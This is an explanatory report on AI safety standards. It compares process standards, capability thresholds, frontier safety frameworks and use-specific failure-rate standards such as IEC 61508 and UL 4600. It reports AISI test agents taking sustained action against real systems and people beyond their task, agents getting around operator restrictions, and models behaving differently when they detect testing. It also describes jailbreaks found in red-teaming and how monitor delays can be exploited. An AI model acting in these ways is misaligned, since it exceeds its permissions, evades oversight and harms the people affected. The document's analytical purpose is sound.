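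The agencies' definition of a "control incident" covers an agent that breaks through its operator's controls without direction from the operator or an attacker. This may include an agent that gets around the database restriction on its own to finish a task, but not one that a customer tricks into revealing an address. The customer receives the same message in both cases, so the retailer needs the log to tell which problem to fix.

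### How developers' own frameworks compare

Large AI developers have written their own risk policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. Ziosi and colleagues compared those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51. They mostly set aside ISO/IEC 42001 because it covers management more broadly.

They found the developers' frameworks less systematic. Most start from a short list of catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, while the standards call for a wider search for risks. The frameworks tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which are usually described in words, and seldom explain how likely or severe the harm would be at each threshold. They rely heavily on tests of the model but don't make clear how a test score translates into a level of risk. Most are also vague about what resources the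 responsible staff will get.

For contrast, the comparison cites aviation, where failures that would prevent a safe landing must occur less than once per billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Citing this figure makes the general standards look more exact than they are, because the limit comes from the US Federal Aviation Administration. ISO 31000 contains no such limit and leaves each organisation to set its own.

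In other respects, the developers' frameworks go further than risk standards. Some provide for incident reporting, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 do not explicitly address, and for testing by outsiders, which risk standards rarely mention. Anthropic and Microsoft run a preliminary assessment to decide whether a model needs a deeper one. Meta links its risk thresholds to three decisions: stop development, do not release, or release.

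Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches. Their evidence consists of published documents, so developers may do more internally than the comparison shows. The comparison also doesn't measure whether companies that follow risk standards have fewer accidents, which is what a buyer would most like to know. The two approaches show signs of converging. In 2026 OpenAI published a framework that it said would draw on national and international risk management standards, CIO Dive reported.

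*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same institute, observes that many developers judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to a baseline such as the company's previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be up to 10 per cent riskier than the last, ten releases could multiply the risk by about 2.6, even though every one of them passes. A standard that requires companies to document their baselines would expose this practice, but to stop it, the standard would also have to restrict which baselines companies may choose.

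An American project, INCITS 594, could turn some of this work into a formal standard. It is to cover the whole process of managing risks unique to the most advanced general-purpose systems, including cyber and biological threats. The committee in charge, INCITS, develops information technology standards and is accredited by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). In June 2026, ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited people from industry, government, universities and civil society to join the project. The head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, publicly backed it. ANSI's announcement gave no date for a draft, and none appears to have become public since.

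### Good records and an unsafe product

Critics of process standards object that a company can carry out every step and still sell an unsafe product. The retailer above decided to accept one leak a year. A rival could accept 50, record its reasons, get its managers' approval and run the same tests. Both could earn the same certificate, since each company sets its own limit. The certificate would do little to help a buyer tell an agent with a 1 per cent risk of serious failure from one with an 11 per cent risk. The AI Act has a similar gap. It requires providers of high-risk systems to test against measures and thresholds they define beforehand, but does not set the threshold values.

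Written procedures can also differ from practice, as they did at the twelve plants in Brearley's account. An audit of the management system might have found the difference, but would have been less likely to show that a specification was weak if everyone followed it.

Defenders of process rules can reply that without such rules there would be much less technical evidence to argue about. If nobody had required the retailer to look for leaks, it might never have learned that six of 2,000 attempts succeeded. NIST's framework calls for testing and evaluation, and NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), published in August, is meant to help organisations carry these out. Bisconti and Galisai would require a company to link each hazard to a control and each control to a test, so that an assessor can see where a link is missing. They also want suppliers to provide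 test environments where outsiders can repeat the tests.

This is a good reason to keep records, and it explains why even a strict technical standard would need process rules behind it. But the records don't help a buyer who sees only the certificate. A buyer who gets the full file can see that the rival tolerates 50 leaks a year and choose another developer, but would again need a private assessment to judge whether 2,000 attempts were enough.

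This has led to proposals for a new type of standard, which would settle some of what companies now decide for themselves. Bisconti and Galisai propose adding sector-specific limits to a general process standard. For a tool that helps decide which patients to treat first, for instance, the sector's standard would set the minimum share of sick patients that the tool must identify. Other proposals prescribe safeguards for models with particular abilities, or require a mathematical proof that a system will stay within set bounds. All of them give up some of the flexibility that makes process rules attractive, because the drafters have to commit to requirements for systems that nobody has built yet.

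## Requirements triggered by what a model can do

Drafters can avoid burdening every future system by making requirements depend on what a model can do. A model that can't help anyone break into a computer network needs no safeguards against that misuse, so its developer could release it freely. If a model can help with break-ins, its developer would have to show that safeguards are in place before releasing it.

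Under such a rule, a developer whose model reaches a capability threshold must not take certain actions until there is evidence that certain safeguards work. The restricted actions might be releasing the model, using it inside the company or training a stronger one. The choice of actions matters because a rule that covers only public release lets the developer keep using a dangerous model internally, where someone could steal it or it could cause harm during a test.

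The rule also has to define "can". A model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and anyone who bypasses the refusals can use that ability. A sensible definition therefore covers whatever a person could get from the model with full access and a stated budget, set to reflect how much an attacker would be willing to spend.

### From forum posts to draft laws

The idea developed partly on internet forums where AI safety researchers discuss policy. In 2022 O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung argued there that lawmakers would rely on private technical standards to regulate the most advanced AI, as they do with other technologies. They urged researchers to turn their best safety practices into standards in time for this. They wanted rules for organisations as well as for systems, so that no company could conclude its system was safe just because it had completed a checklist.

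One reader replied that standards usually spread good practice from the leading firms to everyone else, and that it is hard to influence the leaders through them. This is a serious problem for capability thresholds, because the leading firms reach them first, when there may be no established practice to copy.

By 2023 forum proposals had the if-then form. One would have required a developer whose model could copy itself and pay its own computing bills to spend a fixed share of the training cost on security audits before deploying it. Companies began to write similar rules for themselves. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged other frontier developers to publish their policies before an international summit that November. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness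 Framework* has separate steps for deciding whether a model has reached a threshold, choosing safeguards and judging whether they are sufficient. It also covers safeguards before internal use and further development.

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when models change this fast, but it makes a company's policy a poor benchmark for buyers and insurers.

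Some of the companies also want binding rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, calls for mandatory, capability-based federal requirements on the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems, and none on start-ups or small developers. OpenAI had already supported state legislation on frontier safety in California, New York and Illinois. Lehane argues that people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and that strong safeguards help earn that trust. OpenAI would profit from wider adoption, so its support is some evidence that it expects the benefit to exceed the cost of the rules. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) asks for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It also proposes limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, with the limits tightening as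 the systems' autonomy, capability and risk increase.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposed US laws that would let the government block dangerous models. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would also let a federal agency require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Most of the Act's provisions would not apply for 18 months.

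### A cyber example

Suppose a standard prohibits the public release of any model that would let a person with basic programming skills take over a company's network, until the developer shows that its safeguards prevent this. The drafters build ten imitation company networks with up-to-date software. They set the threshold at gaining control of two networks, with a budget of $5,000 per attempt.

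The developer then runs what the industry calls a frontier capability assessment. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* defines this as a procedure for determining whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security, such as helping with chemical weapons or advanced cyberattacks. Testers use a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and give it the software tools an attacker would have.

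If the model fails on every network, the developer can present a safety case based on inability, which argues that the model is too weak to do the harm in question. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) provides a template for this argument about cyberattacks. In this example the model takes over four networks, so the developer needs safeguards.

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (Duan, Kara and colleagues, 2026) describes five current practices. Developers remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model further to make it safer, monitor how customers use it, restrict who has access, and test it before release to decide the terms. Removing attack code from the training data would be awkward here, because it would also make the model worse at defending networks. The developer instead trains the model to refuse to help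 with attacks, monitors conversations and reserves the full security functions for customers whose identity it has checked.

An outside team then spends 300 hours trying to get the public version to help with an attack. It finds a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets around the safeguards. The standard has to specify how bad a jailbreak must be to stop the release. The Frontier Model Forum proposed a scale for this in November 2026. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability an attacker gains, how widely it works and how easy it is to use, much as an existing scale rates software flaws. The developer fixes the problem, the team fails on its second attempt, and the model goes on sale.

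A retailer can now build its customer-service agent on this model. But the tests did not cover refunds, so the buyer in the earlier example would still assume a 6 per cent chance of a serious failure. The standard mainly protects other companies whose networks the model might have helped someone attack.

### Tiers based on general ability

The standard in this example has one threshold for one danger. In *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes sorting all AI systems into tiers based on their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out long tasks or complex actions with little human oversight. It has strong generality if it has a wide range of uses, including some that its developers did not train it for, and strong intelligence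 if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Its tier depends on how many of the three are strong, with a separate limit on computing power.

| Tier | Trigger | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Safety audits, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Official approval of an assessment that keeps the risk of major harm below a set level |
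| 3 | Strong in all three | Official approval of a safety and security plan | Official certification of a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification and has a kill switch nobody can remove |
| 4 | More than 10²⁷ calculations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the limit |

The institute gives examples to make its definitions easier to apply. It places AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, in Tier 1 because the system is expert at one narrow task. It places OpenAI's o3, a general model with expert-level reasoning, in Tier 2.

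However, a count of general abilities is a crude measure of danger. A model that could only design deadly viruses, but did so better than any human, would be in Tier 1, alongside AlphaFold. A general agent that worked unsupervised at expert level would be in Tier 3 even if its developer had removed all information about viruses and cyberattacks from it.

Tier 3 systems have also become less unusual since the institute wrote its proposal. Lehane reports that AI agents can now do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. Such agents seem strong in all three respects, so their developers would have to supply a mathematical proof before deployment. Unless developers could produce these proofs, the standard would keep many of the most useful systems off the market.

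### A scale based on particular hazards

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy document that circulated in November, proposes that federal agencies create hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and attach required safeguards to each level. The levels are modelled on the Department of Energy's nuclear hazard categories and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for laboratories. NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would test the levels against real incidents and publish them within six months.

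The virus-designing model would rank high on this scale even if it could do nothing else. The scale also makes safeguards easier to choose, since a developer whose model is dangerous only in biology would know to focus on biological risks.

The nuclear and biological comparisons are less helpful for deciding which level a model belongs in. An inspector can work out a nuclear facility's hazard largely from how much radioactive material it holds, and a laboratory usually knows which organisms it keeps. Developers have no such inventory for a model, so they have to discover its abilities by testing. The document proposes placing federal examiners inside AI companies, with full access to models during development, which would partly address this problem. It leaves the levels and the tests for them to the agencies.

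### OpenAI's moving limits

OpenAI's proposal would also restrict development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for complementary national and international standards, common measurements, and common incident-reporting procedures. Earlier that month, Lehane had written that governments should agree on when development ought to slow or stop.

In November the company's chief scientist suggested what to measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn by predicting the next token. If a text has N tokens and the model gave the i-th one a probability of pᵢ just before seeing it, then:

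log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that assigns a probability of one half to every correct token has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Lower values of either mean better prediction. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, although he does not know what those capabilities will be.

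He proposes that developers agree not to pass a common limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. They would then set another limit with its own milestone. One possible milestone is a successor to current monitoring of a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* made the proposal company policy. It says there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

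OpenAI wants a shared limit because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. The same problem keeps firms from cutting pollution voluntarily. But *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI has not specified the first limit or the evidence a developer would need to go past it. Until it does, a developer could endorse the proposal without knowing whether its next model would comply.

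Perplexity also has a weakness as a trigger, because it depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models each give the same sentence a total probability of one in a million. If one uses 10 tokens and the other 15, their perplexities are 4.0 and 2.5, although they predict the sentence equally well. OpenAI staff answered that this is easy to correct, and it is, for instance by measuring perplexity per character instead of per token.

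A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then train models further to reason, use tools and follow instructions. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that OpenAI's own figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. He attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed that progress. Pachocki also wants to use other measurements, but they would have to capture much of the progress, and he has not specified them.

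Mowshowitz still considers perplexity worth publishing because its trend within one company's models shows how fast pretraining is improving. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman objects that a company could deliberately worsen its model's score with little loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to manipulate. Perplexity seems best suited to deciding when developers should run more tests. They can't use it to determine which safeguard a model needs, because a model that is good at biology could have the same score as one that is not.

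### How to specify a safeguard

Any of these schemes also needs a way to decide whether a safeguard is good enough. A rule that requires "effective monitoring" leaves the developer to decide what counts as effective. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) call for technical standards that set measurable security baselines. They consulted more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields, who ranked specifications for the most demanding kind of security testing second among the most cost-effective priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such testing. The paper discloses this and was independently reviewed.

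For a monitor that looks for cyberattacks in customers' conversations, a standard could set four numbers.

| Measure | What it means | Example requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of all conversations that the monitor examines | At least 99 per cent, including those of the developer's own staff |
| Detection rate | Share of the attacks it examines that raise an alarm | At least 90 per cent |
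| False alarm rate | Share of the harmless conversations it examines that raise an alarm | At most 0.1 per cent |
| Detection delay | Time between the first sign of an attack and the alarm | At most 10 minutes |

The numbers in these requirements have to be compatible. Suppose customers hold 10 million conversations a day and 100 of them are attempts to attack a network. A monitor that barely meets these requirements catches 89 of the attempts and raises about 9,900 false alarms. If a person spends five minutes on each alarm, the developer needs more than 100 full-time reviewers, and only about one alarm in 112 will be a real attempt. Making the monitor less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but miss more attacks.

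Whether ten minutes is fast enough depends on the attack. Someone who needs an hour of help to get into a network will lose access partway through, but someone who needs only a single answer will already have it. To stop the second kind of attack, the standard should require a filter that checks each reply before the customer sees it.

A detection rate means little unless the standard also states who attacked and how hard they tried. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models, has addressed this by publishing recommended practices for evaluating safeguards against misuse, with a template for developers to fill in.

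Some measurements already allow comparisons between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by the security company Gray Swan, reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will defeat a model's safeguards. In November 2026 it was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 50 tries would succeed at least once about half the time against Astra and 95 per cent of the time against Neon. Real attempts are not independent, because an attacker can drop a method that fails and reuse one that works. Even so, a low success rate per attempt offers limited protection unless the developer also notices repeated attempts and closes the account. A standard should therefore test the model's safeguards together with the developer's ability to detect and stop repeated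 attempts.

### Safeguards during development

Thresholds for public release come too late for some risks. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (12 October 2026) warns that capabilities have outpaced several of developers' risk management practices, and that risks now emerge during development. AISI lists the new practices and controls it considers most urgent. It hopes these will later inform formal standards, but does not want to make them mandatory. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate models.

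AISI had recently found such a gap in its own work. During a test of cyber capabilities, it gave AI agents internet access to give them the same tools as an attacker. In a few runs, the agents acted against real systems and took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that, before resuming most of its testing, the institute tightened limits on internet access, added monitoring during tests, and reviewed how it designs tests and their environments.

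The incident shows a flaw in the simple order of trigger, test, safeguard and release. Testing whether a model is dangerous can itself be dangerous, so testers need some safeguards before they know the result. A standard could require basic containment for every test of a frontier model and add stricter conditions once the model crosses a threshold.

AISI and OpenAI also both emphasise monitoring during development. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many of the techniques are new, and AISI cautions that some of the most useful ones could become less effective as AI develops. Pachocki expects the same of the main current methods for checking whether a model's aims match its developer's. A developer could therefore meet a monitoring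 requirement with one model and fail it with the next, even if its monitoring had not changed.

Lehane calls monitoring the most urgent subject for an industry standard. For Astra, OpenAI began monitoring everything the model does in a task, including its chain of thought, and required an evaluation of the model's behaviour before more staff could use it. Lehane also wants companies to notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development. Microsoft proposes a control outside the model that can pause, isolate or shut down a high-risk system.

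Nobody can test a model before it exists, so a rule about whether to start training needs a trigger that the developer can estimate in advance. Possible triggers include computing power, which the Future of Life Institute uses in its Tier 4, and expected perplexity. Computing power is easier to count, but developers keep getting more ability from the same amount, so a fixed limit gradually allows more capable models.

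### Vague thresholds and missed capabilities

A threshold that depends on words such as "significant help to a novice" lets a developer decide that its model falls just short. Ziosi and colleagues found that most companies' thresholds relied on this kind of wording. The two-networks rule in the cyber example is much clearer, but the number is arbitrary, because a model that can take over two imitation networks is not importantly different from one that can take over only one.

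Supporters can fairly answer that speed limits are arbitrary too, and drivers still know how fast they may go. An exact threshold lets a developer plan and gives an assessor something specific to dispute. It also gives the developer a reason to test badly, because a model that scores just below the threshold needs no expensive safeguards. The drafters or an outside assessor should therefore decide how much effort the testers must make.

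Even honest testers can miss a capability. A model that can take over a quarter of networks like these would still fail on all ten in about one test out of 18. Someone may later build better tools around the model that let it do more than it did in testing. Some models also detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result.

Drafters can allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level at which serious harm becomes likely, and by requiring new tests when better tools appear. They could also penalise a developer that releases a model without safeguards if the model is later found to have been above the threshold. A developer in doubt would then have a reason to test more thoroughly, or to apply the safeguards anyway.

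These measures come too late if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because it can't recall the copies. They also don't affect other developers' models. AISI found that leading open-weight models matched the cyber capabilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. Safeguards on one company's model may therefore delay attackers by only a few months, unless the standard also covers open models or attackers can't use them.

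A few months can still be useful. Microsoft wants governments and companies to use them to repair software and strengthen critical infrastructure. Some protections work whichever model an attacker uses. OpenAI supports a California bill that would require sellers of synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards, so a person with instructions for making a virus might still be unable to buy the materials.

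### Harms that need no dangerous capability

Many harms come from models that would fall below any capability threshold. A weak model used as a customer-service agent can send a customer's address to a stranger, and may be more likely to do so than a capable one. A lender's scoring model can discriminate even though it only ranks applicants. Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, a chatbot that was weak in all three respects would face no requirements, even if a clinic used it to decide which patients needed urgent care.

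Advocates of thresholds can reply that they never meant thresholds to cover everything. Lehane asks for capability-based rules for a few frontier laboratories and separately endorses a California bill on companion chatbots for children and teenagers. That bill would require age checks, risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls. Its rationale for these requirements is who uses the product.

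This is a reasonable division of labour, but it limits how much capability thresholds can help deployment. They may reassure a government that a model will not help people make weapons, and they spare the developers of weaker models the cost of proving it. A hospital or retailer also needs to know how often a system will fail at the job it was bought for, and a model's tier or hazard level does not show that.

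## Requirements on performance and acceptable risk in a stated use

Safety engineers start with the stated use. They argue that a model can't be called safe or unsafe by itself, because the harm from a mistake depends on what the model is connected to and who relies on it. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a February 2025 workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, records that participants defined safety in several ways but agreed that it depends on context. It gives the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of someone who needs assistance. Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concludes that people should build safe systems with AI as one component instead of waiting for AI itself to be safe.

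A standard of this type names a use and limits how often the system may cause each kind of harm in that use.

### From a use to a failure rate

The drafters first state the intended use and the operating conditions. The retailer's customer-service agent, for example, might be intended to answer written questions in English about products the retailer sells. A question in Portuguese falls outside these conditions, so the agent has to recognise it and pass the customer to a person.

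Next they list the hazards. One is that the agent tells a customer that a recalled heater is safe to plug in.

The drafters then set a tolerable failure rate for each hazard by working backwards from the harm. Suppose 2,000 customers a year ask about a recalled heater, and one in every 1,000 who are wrongly told it is safe dies in a fire. If the drafters tolerate one death in 100,000 years of operation, the agent may give one wrong answer every 100 years, or one in 200,000 such questions. The same standard might allow one wrong answer in 100 to questions about opening hours.

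The retailer then needs evidence that the agent meets the limit. Testing alone would take about 600,000 questions without a wrong answer. The retailer can reduce that number by adding a simple program that compares the heater's model number with the recall list and, if it finds a match, replaces the agent's answer with a warning. If the program catches 99 of every 100 wrong answers, the agent itself may be wrong once in 2,000 questions, and about 6,000 test questions without a wrong answer are enough.

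This saving depends on the agent and the program failing for different reasons. If one customer in 100 misreads the model number, the agent and the program will both look up the wrong heater, and about 20 people a year may hear that a recalled heater is safe. That is 2,000 times the limit, and a better AI model would not help. It would be better for the retailer to forbid the agent from calling any heater safe. Finding problems like this may be more useful than the final number, which rests on guesses about fires.

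After release, the retailer keeps counting wrong answers. If the agent is wrong once in 2,000 questions, the retailer should expect one wrong answer a year before the program's corrections. At that rate, four or more in a year would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, so the standard could require the retailer to withdraw the agent at four. This depends on somebody noticing the wrong answers, and *Science of Safe AI* notes that while a system is running, there is usually no record of the right answer to compare with.

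### Severity and failure rates in IEC 61508

Engineers worked this way long before language models existed. IEC 61508, whose first parts appeared in 1998, is the general standard for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. One such system is a valve that cuts off the fuel when a furnace overheats. The standard's guidance includes a table that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood.

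| Chance per year | Several deaths | One death | Major injury | Minor injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 in 1,000 | I | I | I | II |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | I | I | II | III |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | I | II | III | III |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million | II | III | III | IV |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million | III | III | IV | IV |
| Less than 1 in 10 million | IV | IV | IV | IV |

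Class I risks are unacceptable in any circumstances. A company may tolerate a class II risk only if reducing it is impracticable or would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. It may tolerate a class III risk if reducing it would cost more than the improvement is worth. Class IV risks are acceptable without further reduction. The table is an example that industries can adapt, and the standard also allows a purely qualitative analysis.

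The further a risk exceeds the acceptable limit, the more reliable the protective function has to be. Suppose a chemical reactor overheats once in 20 years and would kill one worker if nothing stopped it. To reduce the risk to one death in 100,000 years, the automatic shutdown may fail at most once in 5,000 times it is needed. IEC 61508 groups such targets into four safety integrity levels. For functions that operate only on demand, Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives a failure rate between one in 10 and one in 100 for level 1, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so this shutdown needs level 3.

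Failure rates suit hardware, which wears out. Ordinary software fails because someone made a mistake in it, so the standard instead prescribes how to develop and check it, with stricter requirements at higher levels. For instance, developers may have to test every branch of a program's logic. This approach doesn't transfer to a trained network, whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers. A test can use all of those numbers and still reveal little about how the network will respond to the next question.

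The 2024 ISO and IEC technical report on functional safety and AI, TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which are available. Nobody has identified adequate methods for class III.

The next edition of IEC 61508 uses these classes. The draft scope published by BSI, the British standards body, covers class I software, and class II software if it also meets the requirements of a companion document, ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft scope does not mention class III, where a large language model probably belongs in most safety roles. Voting on the edition's first part closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists that part as in development.

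A factory could still use a language model under these rules, as long as a conventional protective system limits the effects of the model's mistakes. The recall-list program limits those effects for the retailer.

### Standards for automated vehicles

A car is harder to protect in this way, because stopping suddenly on a motorway is itself dangerous. UL 4600, which covers vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, therefore requires the developer to make a safety case, an argument that the whole system is safe. Phil Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* that the drafters were standardising the safety case rather than the product.

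A safety case for a robotaxi might start with the claim that the vehicle is acceptably safe on certain streets in a certain city. Narrower claims support that one, such as that the vehicle detects pedestrians at night, and test results support each narrower claim. Most of the standard's original 281 pages list things the developer might overlook, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre treads lying on a freshly paved black road. The developer addresses the items that matter for its vehicle.

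UL 4600 first appeared in 2020, two years after an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. A third edition, described in UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023), added examples for trucks. The committee has since considered adding a complete example of a safety case, which was on the agenda for an April 2026 meeting announced in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's notice *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An example would help developers who have never written a safety case, though some would no doubt copy it.

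UL 4600 leaves each developer to set its own limit on acceptable risk, as process standards do. According to UL's *Intent and key principles*, it contains no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk. The developer must state and defend its limit in the safety case, which gives an insurer who reads the document a specific claim to dispute. Koopman explained in 2020 that the independent assessor may be an employee of the developer, and that a company that complies receives no special certificate and may never announce its compliance. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) combines UL 4600 with ISO 5083, another standard on automated driving, to help manufacturers demonstrate that the remaining risk is acceptable.

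IEEE 2846, which Yoo presents as a model standard, covers the narrower question of what an automated car may assume about other road users. An IEEE overview (2022) describes the standard's seven scenarios.

| Scenario | Example of what the car has to assume |
|---|---|
| Driving behind another road user | How hard that road user may brake |
| Driving beside other road users | How fast they may move sideways |
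| Driving between one road user ahead and another behind | How long the one behind takes to respond |
| A pedestrian or other vulnerable road user crosses the car's path | How fast that person may move |
| The car's path meets that of an oncoming road user, as in overtaking | How hard the oncoming road user may accelerate |
| Approaching a junction with other road users in view | How weakly they may brake |
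| Approaching a junction where a bus or building hides other road users | How hard a hidden road user may accelerate |

These assumptions have large effects. Take a car that follows another at the same speed v, needs a time t to react and brakes at a rate b, while the car ahead brakes at a rate a. If b is no greater than a, the gap it needs is:

gap = vt + v²/2b − v²/2a

A car following another at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), which takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 m/s², needs a gap of 45 metres if the car ahead may brake at 10 m/s², the maximum in a German regulation. If the car ahead can be assumed to brake no harder than 6 m/s², the gap need only be 15 metres.

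The committee's rule is to allow for reasonably foreseeable behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has a credible or measurable rate of occurrence. That leaves a wide choice of values. Its review of earlier research found average speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres per second for pedestrians at crossings, and a maximum of 12.4 for a running jaywalker, which is about the fastest any sprinter has ever run. A car that assumed every pedestrian might run that fast would hardly move. Choosing a value therefore means deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the standard mostly leaves that decision to developers. A later IEEE guide, 3321-2024, explains how to find suitable values.

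The standard has no pass/fail criteria for its scenarios either. Its working group also warns, on IEEE's web page *WG*, that the standard doesn't cover perception errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A car could make sound assumptions about pedestrians and still hit one that its perception system misidentified as a shadow.

### UL 3115 and products that contain AI

UL 3115 is much broader and applies to any product with AI in it. It is not yet a full standard. UL Solutions (2025) calls it an outline of investigation, a set of criteria for technology that has no established UL standard. UL split into three organisations in 2022 (*Safety Standards*). One of them, UL Standards & Engagement, publishes standards after a committee of outside experts votes on them. UL 3115 comes from another, the testing company UL Solutions, which wrote the criteria itself and can update them quickly.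 The company also sells certification against them, so it has a commercial interest in criteria that customers can meet.

UL Solutions' AI safety certification appeals to buyers because an assessor examines one product for its intended use. The company's *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services* contrasts this with ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation is run. In March 2026, UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates, for Qcells' energy management system for data centres and Omniconn's platform for running buildings. In the announcement, it said the assessments had confirmed the products' robustness and reliability, but it gave no failure rate for either.

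Two months later the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, described the work in UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026). He said the service relied entirely on reviewing documents that customers submit, with no physical testing, whereas Merrill had tried to burn the asbestos paper himself in 1894. Slone also said in the interview that UL tests how a system responds under different conditions. His two statements are hard to reconcile unless he meant that UL reviews customers' own tests.

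According to Slone, a certificate applies to one version of a product, in one use, at one point in time, and does not mean that the product is free of risk. That is the right scope for a claim about safety in a stated use, but a buyer would still have to ask how often the product fails.

### How many trials a failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which for small p is close to e^(−pn). A tester who wants 95 per cent confidence looks for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

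e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If a system completes n trials without a failure, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to about 4.7 million.

A system that only just meets the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. Even a system with a failure rate one-tenth of the limit has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in the three million trials. Developers therefore need either a large margin of safety or a longer test.

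An AI agent can answer three million test questions fairly quickly, whereas nobody could run three million crash tests. Judging the answers is harder. A person spending one minute on each would need about 28 years of full-time work. A second AI model could judge them faster, but if it tends to make the same errors as the agent, it will mark some wrong answers as right.

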